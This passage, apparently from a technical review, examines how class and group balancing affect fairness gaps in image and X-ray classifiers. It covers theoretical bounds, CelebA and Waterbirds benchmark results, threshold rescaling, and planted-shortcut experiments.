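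For example, suppose that men are 5.7% of all blond people in CelebA but at least 15.7% of those just below the threshold, so κ is 0.1, and that c is also 0.1. The bound is then 22 percentage points. These values of κ and c are invented. The real values depend on what the network has learned, so they can't be calculated from a table of counts.

The second source is group-size imbalance, where group A makes up a share α of the data that is greater than one half. The reference distribution is the one that group balancing produces. The corresponding bound is

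fall in the TPR gap ≥ [κc / (s_A s_B)] × c′ (α − ½)

The new constant, c′, is the minimum rate at which the log-odds just below the threshold rise as group B's share grows. It is above zero only if, among people who look alike to the classifier, those in group B are more likely to be positive. A classifier that isn't given the group averages over both. Suppose a certain appearance is equally common in the two groups, and 70% of the people with it in group B are positive but only 40% in group A. If group B is a tenth of the data, the average is 43% and the classifier predicts negative. If the groups are equal in size, the average is 55% and it predicts positive.

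Ma, Zhang and Zhang point out that this condition is harder to satisfy when positives are rarer in group B. In CelebA, for example, men are less often blond than women, so giving men more weight probably lowers the score of an ambiguous image. Group balancing could then make the network miss more blond people, including blond men.

Class balancing produces neither reference distribution. In the paper, it is the last of three steps towards equal weight for all four cells, after the corrections for prevalence and group size, and it adds a constant shift there too. The paper's guarantee covers the three steps together, so it does not establish that the constant shift alone would narrow the gap.

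### When the conditions fail

The proofs are still useful for class balancing, because they show where a change in the TPR gap comes from. Consider the images that the original classifier labels negative and the new one labels positive. As long as group A keeps the higher TPR,

new TPR gap = old TPR gap − (share of B's positives that switch − share of A's positives that switch)

The gap falls if a larger share of positives switches in group B than in group A. Ma, Zhang and Zhang ensure this with a condition called boundary dominance, which requires group B's share of the positives to exceed its overall share by at least κ everywhere in a band just below the threshold. This condition is stronger than necessary, since the formula depends only on the total number of positives that switch in each group. If group B's positives are under-represented among the images that switch, the correction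 widens the gap.

In the two-group example, when the threshold drops from 1.5 to 0.5, the classifier finds another 38% of group B's positives and another 24% of group A's, so the gap between their miss rates shrinks by 14 percentage points. When the threshold drops from 3.0 to 0.5, it finds another 67% of group B's positives and another 77% of group A's, so the gap grows by 10 points. Group B gains less than group A here because many of its positives still score below 0.5.

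For class balancing in CelebA, the images with an ordinary score between 14.9% and 50% would switch. A developer with demographic labels for a validation set can count the blond men and blond women in that range before retraining. If that range contains 40% of the blond men and 20% of the blond women, a pure shift will reduce the TPR gap by 20 percentage points, provided women keep the higher TPR. The developer can predict the change in the FPR gap in the same way, using the non-blond men and women in that range.

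A second condition is that group A's TPR remains at least as high as group B's after the correction. Otherwise, the correction can overshoot and leave group A behind group B, possibly by more than group B trailed before.

The theorems don't cover false positives. Ma, Zhang and Zhang study only the TPR gap and list equalized odds among future extensions. The prevalence correction raises each score or leaves it unchanged, so neither group's FPR can fall. A proven improvement in the TPR gap therefore doesn't rule out a gap shift like the one in the two-group example.

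Their simulations give another reason not to judge by the gap alone. They trained logistic regression on 3,000 examples from each of two groups and replaced positives in group B with negatives, reducing the positives from 1,500 to 30. The TPR gap grew at first, but under extreme imbalance it shrank again because the classifier missed more and more positives in both groups. When they instead cut group B from 3,000 examples to 60 and enlarged group A to compensate, the gap generally grew while overall performance changed comparatively little.

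Ma, Zhang and Zhang note, as Schrouff and colleagues do, that giving equal weight to all four combinations of group and label may not remove the gap. The two groups' positive examples still differ in ways that affect the classifier's scores, so a different share of each may score above the threshold. Ma, Zhang and Zhang therefore also propose a method that searches for unequal weights that work better.

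### Groups whose labels are not equally reliable

Equal numbers may also be the wrong target when the labels are noisier for one group. Borza, Estornell and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, model a case with a single feature. A person's label is positive when the feature plus random noise exceeds a cutoff. The noise has standard deviation σ₀ in group 0 and σ₁ in group 1, and the classifier estimates each group's cutoff from n₀ or n₁ examples. More noise makes the estimate less accurate, and more examples make it more accurate. The expected difference in error between the groups is

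√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

and it is zero when

n₀ = (σ₀² / σ₁²) n₁

If labels for hair colour were twice as noisy for men as for women, a developer with 1,000 images of women would need 4,000 images of men for equal accuracy. With 1,000 images of each, the error would be twice as large for men as for women.

The result depends on strong simplifications. The proof gives each group its own cutoff, whereas an image classifier normally applies one cutoff to everybody. It also counts only the error from estimating the cutoff, and treats the distance between the estimated and true cutoffs as if it were the error rate. With unlimited data, the predicted gap disappears for any mix of groups. But the group with noisier labels would still have more errors, because no classifier could predict the noise.

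The ratio also refers to distinct people. Upsampling only repeats images of the same people, which adds no new information about where the cutoff lies. With a fixed dataset, the only way to reach the ratio may be to discard images of the group with the cleaner labels. This is a form of levelling down, because it makes that group's accuracy worse without improving the other group's.

Borza and colleagues found some support for the broader idea in tabular data. They trained class-balanced models to predict recovery in intensive care, varying one group's share of the 2,000 training records from none to all. When they drew records at random from all hospitals, age was the only attribute for which some mix gave both groups the same AUROC. For sex and ethnicity, one group did better whatever its share. They suggest a large difference in noise could explain this, but did not measure the noise.

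### Finite data, limited models and learned features

In the ideal case, subsetting, upsampling and upweighting all give the same classifier, but the networks that LaBonte and colleagues trained on CelebA behaved differently after subsetting and upsampling. One reason real networks depart from the ideal case is that they can memorise a finite training set. A solution with zero loss remains optimal whatever the weights, as Menon and colleagues note, so upweighting may hardly move the threshold.

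The offset reduces error in real networks, though its theoretical size is not always the best one. Menon and colleagues tested it on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of animals and vehicles in ten classes, in which the most common class had 100 times as many training images as the rarest. Ordinary training gave an average error of 27.2% across the classes. Applying the offset after training reduced this to 22.6%, and building it into the loss reduced it to 22.3%. The best result, 19.1%, came from multiplying the offset by a tuned factor, which helps because the scores of neural networks are often badly calibrated. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the class ratio implicit in a limited model's predictions can differ from the ratio in its training data, and estimates the implicit ratio from the predictions instead.

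A network can therefore fail the offset test even if balancing only moved its threshold. A looser version of the test does not assume a particular size for the shift. The developer adjusts the ordinary network's threshold until it labels the same share of test images positive as the balanced network does, then compares each group's TPR and FPR between the two networks. Differences too large to be due to chance cannot come from a common shift of any size.

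Such differences are likely when a model is too simple for its task. For example, a classifier may be able to draw only a straight line between two classes whose true boundary is curved. Ordinary training places the line to suit the common class. Class balancing may tilt the line as well as move it, and tilting it changes how the classifier ranks the images. Ma, Lyu and Zhang prove that extra weight on the rare class can then raise the AUROC, which a new threshold cannot do, provided that the model is capable of a better ranking than ordinary training found. In their simulations, the improvement did not grow steadily with the amount of added data. Their results concern the population as a whole, and a ranking that is better overall could still be worse for a particular group.

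Limited model capacity can also cause gaps by itself. On census data for predicting income, Borza and colleagues found that changing a group's share of the training data made little difference except at the extremes. Allowing more and deeper decision trees generally reduced the gaps in TPR, FPR and AUROC, and tended to improve overall accuracy. This is evidence that a better model can reduce gaps, although the most complex models lost some overall AUROC.

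Finally, the derivation treats the image x as fixed, but a network classifies features that it has learned from the training images. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) shows how this can invalidate the offset, which assumes that p(x | Y) is the same in training and testing. Fine-tuning all the parameters of a large pretrained network drew the training images of each class close together in feature space, but new images of the rare classes remained widely scattered, so p(x | Y) differed between training and testing. If the features fit the 1,387 blond men in CelebA's training set but not other blond men, adding 1.74 to every score will correct some of the network's misses, but it will also cause more false alarms and won't improve the features.

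## Benchmark experiments: class balancing and the worst-served cell

Most direct tests of class balancing train networks on CelebA with and without balancing and compare their worst-group accuracy (WGA). Under ordinary training the worst cell is blond men, so WGA is the men's TPR, and lowering the threshold for "blond" raises it automatically. A higher WGA is therefore weak evidence that a network has become better at recognising blond men, and it doesn't reflect any extra false positives among people who are not blond.

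WGA is also noisy. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men among 19,962 faces, according to LaBonte and colleagues. Each of these men accounts for more than half a percentage point of WGA, and a WGA of 80% is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

### Networks tuned for the worst cell

Most later work starts from a comparison by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. They took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on the large ImageNet collection, and trained it further on CelebA and Waterbirds. They also trained a language model on two text datasets. For each method and dataset, they tried 50 random combinations of learning rate, batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and ran each combination five times. They kept the combination and stopping point with the highest worst-group accuracy (WGA) on a validation set. This selection requires sex labels for the whole CelebA validation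 set, even for methods that don't use them in training.

| Training method | Group labels in training? | WGA, CelebA | WGA, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 85.5 ± 1.0 |
| Class upsampling | No | 82.9 ± 2.2 | 86.1 ± 0.7 |
| Class subsetting | No | 79.9 ± 3.3 | 82.4 ± 1.7 |
| Cell upsampling | Yes | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 87.6 ± 1.6 |
| Cell subsetting | Yes | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 89.1 ± 1.1 |

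The figures after the ± signs are standard deviations over the five runs. On CelebA, class upsampling beat ordinary training by 3.2 points, or about six more blond men classified correctly, and class subsetting made no difference. The differences on CelebA among the methods that ignore sex in training were not statistically significant. Balancing the cells did somewhat better, but still beat ordinary training by only 5 or 6 points.

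The ordinary network's WGA of 79.7% is surprisingly high, almost twice the 41.1% that Sagawa and colleagues got from ordinary training on the same task. The best ordinary setting used a weight decay of 0.1, a thousand times the smallest value that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues tried. Choosing among many networks by their accuracy on blond men had evidently already produced most of the improvement that balancing could have added.

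### Choosing a model without demographic labels

A developer who balances by class because nobody recorded sex or race can't choose a model in this way. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues therefore repeated the selection using average validation accuracy, which needs no demographic labels. Averaged over the four datasets, WGA fell steeply:

| Training method | Chosen by WGA | Chosen by average accuracy | Fall |
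|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.5 | 57.9 | 15.6 |
| Class upsampling | 76.2 | 63.1 | 13.1 |
| Class subsetting | 69.6 | 45.2 | 24.4 |
| Cell upsampling | 78.4 | 61.2 | 17.2 |
| Cell subsetting | 78.8 | 68.4 | 10.4 |

The drops are much larger than the differences between methods in the first column. With the poorer criterion, class upsampling slightly outperformed cell upsampling, even though cell upsampling uses demographic labels in training. Average accuracy is a bad guide in CelebA because blond men are 0.9% of the faces, so a network can misclassify all of them and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

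Later work found a better criterion for choosing models that also needs no demographic labels. In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. Their hardest setting had no group labels for training or validation, and there they chose models by worst-class accuracy, which on CelebA is the lower of the accuracies on blond and non-blond people. The resulting WGA on CelebA was 5.0 points below that of the best possible choice, compared with 18.6 points below when they chose by overall accuracy. Over six datasets, the average shortfalls were 1.8 and 15.0 points. Much of the fall that Youbi Idrissi and colleagues measured thus came from the choice of criterion, and they could have avoided it without recording anyone's sex.

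Class balancing also made more difference in this setting. On CelebA, WGA was 57.6% with ordinary training, 69.6% with class upweighting and 74.1% with class upsampling. Yang and colleagues also trained networks on chest X-rays, with cells that combine race, sex and the label "no finding". On CheXpert, a Stanford collection with a strong class imbalance, class upsampling raised WGA from 41.7% to 74.3%. On MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection whose classes are closer in size, WGA fell from 68.6% to 67.5%.

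A jump like the one on CheXpert needs careful interpretation. If "no finding" is the rare label, balancing makes the network classify more X-rays as healthy. Accuracy then rises for healthy patients in the worst-served group, but the network may miss more disease.

### Collapse during long training

LaBonte and colleagues tested class balancing with standard settings for every method and without stopping training early. They trained on CelebA for 20 epochs (passes through the data), about three times the usual number of training steps. By then the network, ConvNeXt-V2, fitted the training images almost perfectly. With class upsampling and class upweighting, WGA collapsed during training and ended no better than without balancing. With class subsetting, WGA did not collapse and finished at 74.1%. Two other families of network, ResNet and Swin Transformer, showed the same pattern.

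LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the cause is overfitting to the 1,387 blond men. If so, the length of training matters, because class upsampling draws each of them about 67 times in 20 epochs. Upweighting draws them less often but multiplies their loss.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, however. Subsetting and upsampling both make blond men 2.9% of the images that the network sees, so after the same number of training steps each blond man has appeared equally often. But an epoch has 48,534 images with subsetting and 162,770 with upsampling. If both train for 20 epochs, the network sees each blond man 20 times with subsetting and 67 times with upsampling. Subsetting also repeats the non-blond images as often as the blond ones, so repetition doesn't favour memorising either class. LaBonte and colleagues did not run an experiment that separates these possibilities.

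Hill and colleagues later found more evidence consistent with the overfitting explanation. When they used sex labels to balance all four cells of CelebA, upsampling and upweighting also collapsed, but subsetting did not. Cell upsampling repeats blond men far more often than class upsampling does, so having group labels doesn't stop a network from memorising a small cell.

The collapse is consistent with the good result for class upsampling in the earlier comparison. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also saw the WGA of upsampled networks peak early and then decline. Their best class-upsampled CelebA network came from about epoch 19 of 60, and their best ordinary network from about epoch 40. They could stop near the peak because their validation set recorded sex, whereas LaBonte and colleagues deliberately trained past the peak. LaBonte and colleagues accept that well-timed early stopping seems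 to prevent the collapse, but object that timing it may require labels that a developer doesn't have.

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues point out that stopping early also makes upsampling more like subsetting. One epoch of class upsampling on CelebA draws about 97% of the blond images at least once but only 44% of the others, so the network in effect trains on a random subset of the common class.

Worst-class accuracy may work as a substitute for worst-group accuracy (WGA) when group labels are missing. LaBonte and colleagues chose the same balancing method with either metric on both image datasets. They did not test whether worst-class accuracy can also be used to decide when to stop training.

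### When the small cell belongs to the common class

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues advised against class subsetting, which did worse than ordinary training on Waterbirds and on both text datasets. They suggested that randomly discarding examples may remove most of the worst cell. Subsetting does remove most of the landbirds over water in Waterbirds, but it removes none of CelebA's blond men, because they belong to the rare class. LaBonte and colleagues use this difference to explain why subsetting helps on CelebA and hurts on Waterbirds.

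They attribute the harm to the cell's smaller share of the data. But class upsampling reduces that share by the same amount, from 3.8% to 2.5%, and it did no harm on Waterbirds in the experiments of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. The more likely cause is the loss of distinct images, since upsampling keeps all 184 images of landbirds over water, even though it shows them less often.

The same could happen to people. Suppose a hospital's collection contains few healthy patients over 80, and "healthy" is the common class. Subsetting would discard most of these patients, leaving the network with fewer examples of healthy lungs at that age. The network would then probably produce more false alarms for older patients, and comparing TPRs would not reveal this.

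LaBonte and colleagues propose a compromise called mixture balancing, which randomly discards images from the common class until it reaches a chosen ratio to the rare class, such as two to one, and then upsamples the rare class to match. On Waterbirds, a two-to-one ratio keeps about 111 of the 184 landbirds on water backgrounds and repeats each waterbird image less often than full upsampling does. This gave a worst-group accuracy of 81.1%, against 79.9% for upsampling alone. On CelebA, mixture balancing greatly reduced the collapse but did not beat subsetting, as expected when the common class has no small cell to protect.

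Discarding images is necessary. LaBonte and colleagues tried keeping all the images and upsampling the rare class only partway, which also limits repetition, but this did worse than mixture balancing because it leaves the classes unequal.

The choice of balancing method also affects whether a larger network improves WGA. With a suitable method, WGA generally rose with network size, by up to 12 points among networks that fitted their training data perfectly. Without class balancing, or with an unsuitable method, WGA stayed flat or fell. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, so a developer who tracked only average accuracy would not have noticed that WGA had failed to improve.

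### Retraining only the last layer

If the damage comes from memorising training images, one remedy is last-layer retraining, which replaces only the trained network's final layer and trains the new one on held-out images. Earlier work had found that this improves worst-group accuracy (WGA) even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training set, so the method seemed to have no drawback.

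Hill and colleagues' measurements did not support the explanation they first suspected, neural collapse, in which the features of all training images in a class shrink towards a single point. Under this explanation, majority cells would dominate that point, and fresh images would undo the damage. The features had not collapsed after a normal amount of training or after three times as much.

They then varied the ratio of the smaller cell to the larger within each class from 0.05 to 1, separately for the first round of training and for the held-out images, while keeping the classes equal and the amount of data in each stage constant. To make the comparison fair, they gave the networks without retraining the held-out images as extra training data. Retraining clearly improved WGA only when the cells were better balanced in the held-out images than in the training set, and it lowered WGA when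 they were less balanced. The correlation between WGA from retraining at a given ratio and WGA from ordinary training at that ratio was above 0.9 on Waterbirds but averaged about 0.75 on CelebA, where one of the five coefficients was only 0.35.

Most of the improvement from retraining on held-out images came from better balance. In the earlier CelebA experiments, the first round of training used class upsampling, which damaged the network and left plenty of room for improvement. In the Waterbirds experiments, the held-out images came from the validation set, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds.

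Class-balanced retraining is still useful for repairing damaged networks, and on CelebA it needed only half of the validation set, which included about 91 blond men. Yang and colleagues similarly found across their datasets that when class imbalance or a misleading association was the main problem, balancing only the final classifier raised WGA substantially, while balancing only the feature-learning stage did not.

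Neither result shows how the new final layer improves WGA. The layer may weigh the features differently, which changes how the network ranks faces, or it may mainly add a constant to every score, which is the same as lowering the threshold. Hill and colleagues did not separate these two effects.

### Did the disparity move?

Accuracy in all four cells would show whether the disparity moved to false positives, but Youbi Idrissi, LaBonte, Hill and their colleagues published only WGA and average accuracy. The closest evidence is in an appendix by LaBonte and colleagues, which reports which hair-colour class had the larger difference in accuracy between its two cells after class balancing. It was the blond class in all three runs. However, they subtracted the accuracy of the cell with fewer images from that of the cell with more, which here means men's from women's. If the network wrongly labelled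 many more non-blond women than non-blond men as blond, the difference for the non-blond class would be negative, and the blond class would still have the larger value. The comparison therefore can't rule out that the disparity moved to false positives.

A stable average accuracy, which Hill and colleagues report for most balancing methods, does not rule out a higher false positive rate for non-blond women. These women make up about half of the test set, so their false positive rate can rise by two points while average accuracy falls by only one.

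Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, give enough figures for a partial reconstruction. They trained a small ResNet on CelebA three times with each method and report WGA, average accuracy and the plain mean of the four cells' accuracies. With ordinary training these were 34.5%, 95.5% and 77.7%. With class upweighting they were 70.6%, 94.2% and 88.7%. Combining them with the number of test images in each cell gives the following estimates, if non-blond women were flagged at least as often as non-blond men:

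| | Ordinary training | Class upweighting |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, men | 34.5% | 70.6% |
| TPR, women | about 79% | about 95% |
| TPR gap | about 45 points | about 24 points |
| FPR, both sexes together | about 1.5% | about 5.6% |

Class upweighting roughly halved the TPR gap by raising the TPR for both groups, with a larger increase for blond men than for blond women. But false positives almost quadrupled. In the test set, the classifier correctly identified about 65 more blond men and 390 more blond women, and wrongly labelled about 700 more people as blond.

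The three figures don't determine how the false positives were split between men and women. With ordinary training, the FPR gap was at most 2.7 points. If 2% of non-blond men were misclassified as blond after class upweighting, the women's rate was 8.4%, and the gap grew to 6.4 points. The gap could have stayed within 2.7 points only if the men's rate rose above 4%, from 1.6% or less. That seems unlikely in a network that has learned to associate blond hair with women. Part of the disparity therefore probably moved from blond men to non-blond women, although the FPR gap grew by less than the TPR gap shrank.

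Yang and colleagues also found that, across many methods, higher WGA tended to go with lower precision, the share of people given a label who belong to that class. On CelebA, upsampling by cell with sex labels raised WGA from 62.6% to 87.4%, but the share of people the classifier labelled blond who were not blond rose from about 24% to 36%. AUROC hardly changed, from 98.4% to 98.1%, so the ranking had not improved for the test set as a whole.

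### A new threshold as the rival explanation

Seo and Han also tested how much of the gain a developer could get without any balancing. They multiplied an already trained network's score for each class by a constant and predicted the class with the higher product. With two classes, the network then answers "blond" when

s₁R > s₀(1 − R), or equivalently R > s₀ / (s₀ + s₁)

where s₁ and s₀ are the constants for blond and non-blond. Rescaling is thus a change of threshold. Seo and Han chose the constants that gave the best WGA on a validation set with sex labels:

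| Training method | WGA as trained | WGA with the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 34.5 | 82.8 |
| Class upweighting | 70.6 | 82.7 |
| Class subsetting | 65.7 | 80.8 |
| Cell upweighting | 88.6 | 90.0 |
| Cell subsetting | 87.8 | 88.3 |

With a new threshold, the ordinary network beat both class-balanced networks as trained. This comparison somewhat favours the ordinary network, because only its threshold was tuned for WGA. The last column gives a fairer comparison, with every network at its best threshold. There, class upweighting did no better than ordinary training, and class subsetting did slightly worse. Seo and Han conclude that class upweighting only picks one point on a trade-off between WGA and average accuracy, which the ordinary network can already reach by changing its threshold. On Waterbirds, the ordinary network was also ahead at the best thresholds, with 81.6% against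 79.4% for class upweighting and 75.9% for class subsetting.

This is the strongest benchmark evidence that class balancing mostly acts as a change of threshold, but a full test would compare each sex's TPR and FPR at matched thresholds. The experiments could also miss a small improvement in ranking, because each method had three runs and the rescaled WGAs on CelebA had standard deviations of 3 to 5 points.

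It would also explain why the benefit of class balancing varies so much between studies. The ordinary CelebA network had a WGA of 34.5% in Seo and Han's experiments, 57.6% in those of Yang and colleagues and 79.7% in those of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. The best form of class balancing added 36, 17 and 3 percentage points respectively. Choosing a network for its accuracy on blond men, or on blond people generally, favours networks that predict "blond" more often, which leaves less room for class balancing to raise WGA.

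The threshold that maximizes WGA adds errors for non-blond people that WGA does not show. Lowering the threshold raises accuracy for blond men and reduces it for non-blond people, so WGA is highest where the accuracy of blond men equals that of the worse-off non-blond cell. At the maximum of about 83%, the network therefore wrongly flags as blond roughly 17% of non-blond people of one sex, almost certainly women, compared with 2% or 3% before. The accuracy gap between blond men and blond women shrinks, but a large new gap probably opens between non-blond women and non-blond men.

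With cell upweighting, the network's best worst-group accuracy (WGA) is 90%, which means that it finds about 90% of blond men while wrongly labeling as blond no more than about 10% of non-blond people of either sex. This is 7 points higher than the ordinary network reaches at its own best threshold, so adjusting a shared threshold could not have produced the gain. The upweighted network separates the classes better within each sex, or better aligns the scores of the two sexes.

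Some of that improvement is available without retraining. Seo and Han sorted the validation images into 20 clusters with similar features and chose separate constants for each cluster. This raised the ordinary network's WGA to 87.2% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds. Forming the clusters doesn't require sex labels, but choosing the constants does, and the method needs a reasonable number of labelled images. Choosing a single threshold using 1% of the validation set, which contained only about two blond men, still gave an average WGA of 79.2%, though results varied widely between runs. Choosing separate thresholds for 20 clusters using the same 1% gave only 60.4%.

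## Experiments in which the cause of the gap is known

In ordinary photographs and X-rays, nobody knows how much of a gap comes from the mix of the training data. If a network correctly labels more blond men as blond after resampling, it may have stopped using sex as a clue to hair colour, or it may only have a lower threshold for predicting blond hair. Some researchers therefore create the cause themselves by building a shortcut into the training data. A shortcut is a visible feature that predicts the label in that data but has nothing to do with what the label means. The researchers then check whether the network still relies on the shortcut after resampling.

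*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* adds two artefacts to chest X-rays, a hospital tag in the bottom left corner and a set of bright vertical lines. Each artefact appears with probability p in X-rays that show the disease and 1 − p in those that don't. At p = 0.9, 90% of the diseased X-rays and 10% of the others carry the tag. In the test images p is 0.5, so the artefacts don't help predict the disease, and a network that relies on them makes mistakes that a network relying on the lungs would avoid. The paper uses this design to check a method for finding subgroups on which a network performs poorly, but the same design can test resampling.

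### A shortcut that is stronger in one group

A 2025 experiment used a planted shortcut to test which labels a developer should balance by. It has three binary variables: the class Y, the shortcut A and another attribute S. The shortcut matches the class for 95% of the people in one S group and 80% in the other. In the chest X-ray version, the class is pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), the shortcut is a pacemaker, and S is the patient's sex. The pacemakers are real, but the researchers created the association by choosing which X-rays to include. This left 3,225 of the 4,862 images that had pacemaker labels.

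If a pacemaker goes with effusion, the training data have this composition:

| | First sex, no pacemaker | First sex, pacemaker | Second sex, no pacemaker | Second sex, pacemaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effusion | 23.75% | 1.25% | 20% | 5% |
| Effusion | 1.25% | 23.75% | 5% | 20% |

Bayes' rule shows how this can produce a gap between the sexes. For the first sex, a pacemaker is 19 times as common with effusion as without it, so its presence should add log 19 = 2.94 to the log-odds of effusion. For the second sex, it is only four times as common and should add 1.39. A network that can tell the sexes apart will therefore give the pacemaker more weight in patients of the first sex. On test images where pacemakers and effusion are unrelated, the pacemaker cue is wrong half the time in both sexes, but it harms predictions more in the first because the network gives it more weight there.

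The researchers tried resampling with many different groupings, and also group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which Sagawa and colleagues developed for neural networks. Resampling fixes the weight of every group before training. Group DRO changes the weights as training proceeds, giving more to whichever groups currently have the highest loss, so that the network works towards

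the smallest possible value of max over groups g of L_g

where L_g is the average loss in group g. The performance gaps between the two S groups, averaged over resampling and group DRO, were:

| Groups used for balancing | Gap between the S groups |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 0.064 |
| Class | 0.077 |
| S | 0.072 |
| Shortcut and class | 0.032 |
| Shortcut, class and S | 0.020 |

Balancing by shortcut and class halved the gap without using S, while balancing by S did not reduce it. The researchers describe groupings that ignore the shortcut as generally harmful.

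The evidence for harm is weak, however. In the training data, each class already makes up half of the images, and so does each S group. Resampling by either one multiplies every image's weight by 1, so it is the same as ordinary training apart from chance. The increases of 0.013 and 0.008 lie within the spread that the researchers report. Group DRO could have made a real difference, because the losses of two equally large groups can diverge during training, but an average over both methods can't show whether it did. Because the classes and S groups were already balanced, resampling by either one could not have helped here.

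The same is true of jointly balancing class and S, because each of the four combinations of effusion and sex already makes up a quarter of the data. The odds ratio between class and sex is therefore 1. A developer who checked the training set for an association between disease and sex would find none, yet the network would still perform worse on one sex. Balancing by pacemaker alone would not help either, because half of the patients already have one.

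Harm is more plausible with methods that do more than change weights. The researchers also trained a separate classifier for each group, and the groupings based on S again did badly. When the data are split by sex, each classifier learns from half of the data, and one learns from patients in whom the pacemaker predicts the label correctly 95% of the time.

The experiment also had a CelebA version, with blond hair as the class, perceived gender as the shortcut and smiling as S. Balancing class and gender jointly, which would be useless in the X-ray data, is the right correction for the shortcut there. Whether a demographic label is the right one to balance by therefore depends on whether the network uses the demographic trait itself as a clue or uses something else that is a better clue in one group than in another.

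### Measuring what resampling leaves behind

To explain why some groupings work, the researchers calculated how far the reweighted training data remain from unbiased data, in which all eight combinations of class, shortcut and S are equally common. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

KL = Σ (1/8) log[(1/8) / pⱼ]

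Here pⱼ is the weighted share of combination j. (The paper writes the two distributions in the opposite order, but the order used here reproduces its figures.) The divergence is 0.527 in the original data and does not change after balancing by class, by S, by shortcut, or by class and S together. Balancing by shortcut and class reduces it to 0.113, and balancing by all three variables reduces it to zero.

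The remaining 0.113 reflects opposite associations between pacemakers and class in the two sexes. Balancing by shortcut and class makes these associations cancel, so pacemakers don't help predict the class in the data as a whole. By the paper's weights, the pacemaker still matches the class for 73% of the first sex but now matches it for only 36% of the second. The second sex also grows from 50% to 63% of the data. A network that recognises sex can still use pacemakers to predict the class by treating them as evidence for opposite classes in the two sexes. This may be why a somewhat larger gap remained than after balancing by all three variables.

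In all four datasets, which include handwritten digits and online comments, a lower divergence went with a higher AUROC on unbiased test data across the groupings. This also held in the digit dataset when the shortcut was weaker, matching the class in 85% of images in one group and 70% in the other. The correlation was then −0.987 for resampling and −0.967 for group DRO. These correlations are less impressive than they look, because every grouping has a divergence of 0, 0.113 or 0.527, apart from one with deliberately wrong labels. They mainly reflect the difference between groupings that link the shortcut to the class and those that don't.

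The calculation also requires shortcut labels, which a developer who doesn't know about the shortcut won't have. The researchers therefore tried Just Train Twice, a method that trains one network, gives extra weight to the images it misclassifies and then trains a second. On the X-rays, the AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.791 when they used shortcut and class labels in the validation set to choose the final model. It was 0.734 when they chose by overall accuracy, and also when they grouped the validation images only by class. On CelebA, Yang and colleagues had found class-based selection a good substitute for demographic labels. It may have worked there because the worst cell belongs to the rare class, whereas in the X-rays both classes are equally common and pacemakers are equally misleading in both. This evidence is thin, because exactly the same AUROCs recur for several ways of choosing, which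 suggests that the researchers were choosing between only a handful of networks.

### When joint balancing removes the cause

Schrouff and colleagues planted several kinds of shortcut to find out when joint balancing works. Their weighting formula gives every image in a cell the same weight, so it changes how common each cell is but not what its images look like. Whether this is enough depends on how the images were produced. The researchers describe that process with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects.

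In their simplest graph, a hidden factor correlates class with group, and each determines a different part of the image. They built this case from handwritten digits, where the class is whether the digit is below 5 and the group determines whether a band of noise at the top is red or blue. The noise is red for 95% of the small digits and 10% of the large ones. A network that looked only at the colour would be right 92.5% of the time on such data and 50% on test images where colour and digit are unrelated. Both classes are about equally common, so class balancing could not have weakened the link between colour and class.

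The second graph describes a task in which the content causes the label. Here Schrouff and colleagues used text, predicting whether readers found a product review helpful, and changed the spelling of common words to mark the group. The third graph adds a second shortcut to the digits, a green cross on the left or right. In the fourth, class and group jointly determine the colour, so that one visible feature depends on both. Tested on data without the planted associations, the networks gave these results:

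| Case | Training data | Accuracy | WGA | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | Original | 71.7% | 38.0% | 0.539 |
| Simple shortcut | Jointly balanced | 88.0% | 83.6% | 0.018 |
| Content causes the label (text) | Class-balanced | 55.8% | 9.2% | 0.542 |
| Content causes the label (text) | Jointly balanced | 58.3% | 39.9% | 0.060 |
| Second shortcut | Jointly balanced | 64.7% | 55.5% | 0.094 |
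| Entangled colour | Jointly balanced | 67.2% | 0.0% | 0.554 |

The last column is the difference between the groups' average scores, calculated within each class and then averaged over the two classes. (The paper's formula defines WGA as the lowest accuracy in any group, but the figures only make sense as the lowest in any cell. Two equally large groups can't average 71.7% if one of them scores 38%.)

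In the simple case, joint balancing removed the cause of the gap. Worst-group accuracy more than doubled, overall accuracy rose by 16 points, and the gap nearly vanished in both classes, so the disparity did not move from one error type to the other. Schrouff and colleagues could also recover the colour from the network's internal features 99.6% of the time before balancing, but only 48.6% of the time afterwards, which is no better than guessing. This is much stronger evidence that balancing removed the cause than a higher worst-group accuracy on CelebA, because changing the decision threshold would not have removed the colour from the features.

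The result was similar for chest X-rays when the researchers knew which attributes to balance. *MIMM-X* (2025) made both sex and age misleading clues to pleural effusion. After rebalancing on both attributes, sex and age could be predicted from the features used to detect effusion little better than chance. Only the paper's own method did comparably well; with the other methods, the attributes could still be predicted correctly more than 60% of the time. Rebalancing requires a label for every attribute it is meant to correct.

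Balancing can leave a shortcut in place when one of those labels is missing. In the digits with a second shortcut, Schrouff and colleagues balanced digit and colour but not the cross, which was on one side for 20% of the small digits and 90% of the large ones. Because the cross was also correlated with the colour, balancing the colour weakened that correlation from −0.60 to −0.16 but didn't remove it. The network still used the cross, and its accuracy was 76.9% on the balanced data, where the cross was informative, and 64.7% on test images where it wasn't. The remaining gap between the colour groups was fairly small, so a developer who measured only that gap would probably have called the balancing a success. The paper gives no result for this case without balancing, so the experiment shows that the remedy was incomplete but not that it did harm.

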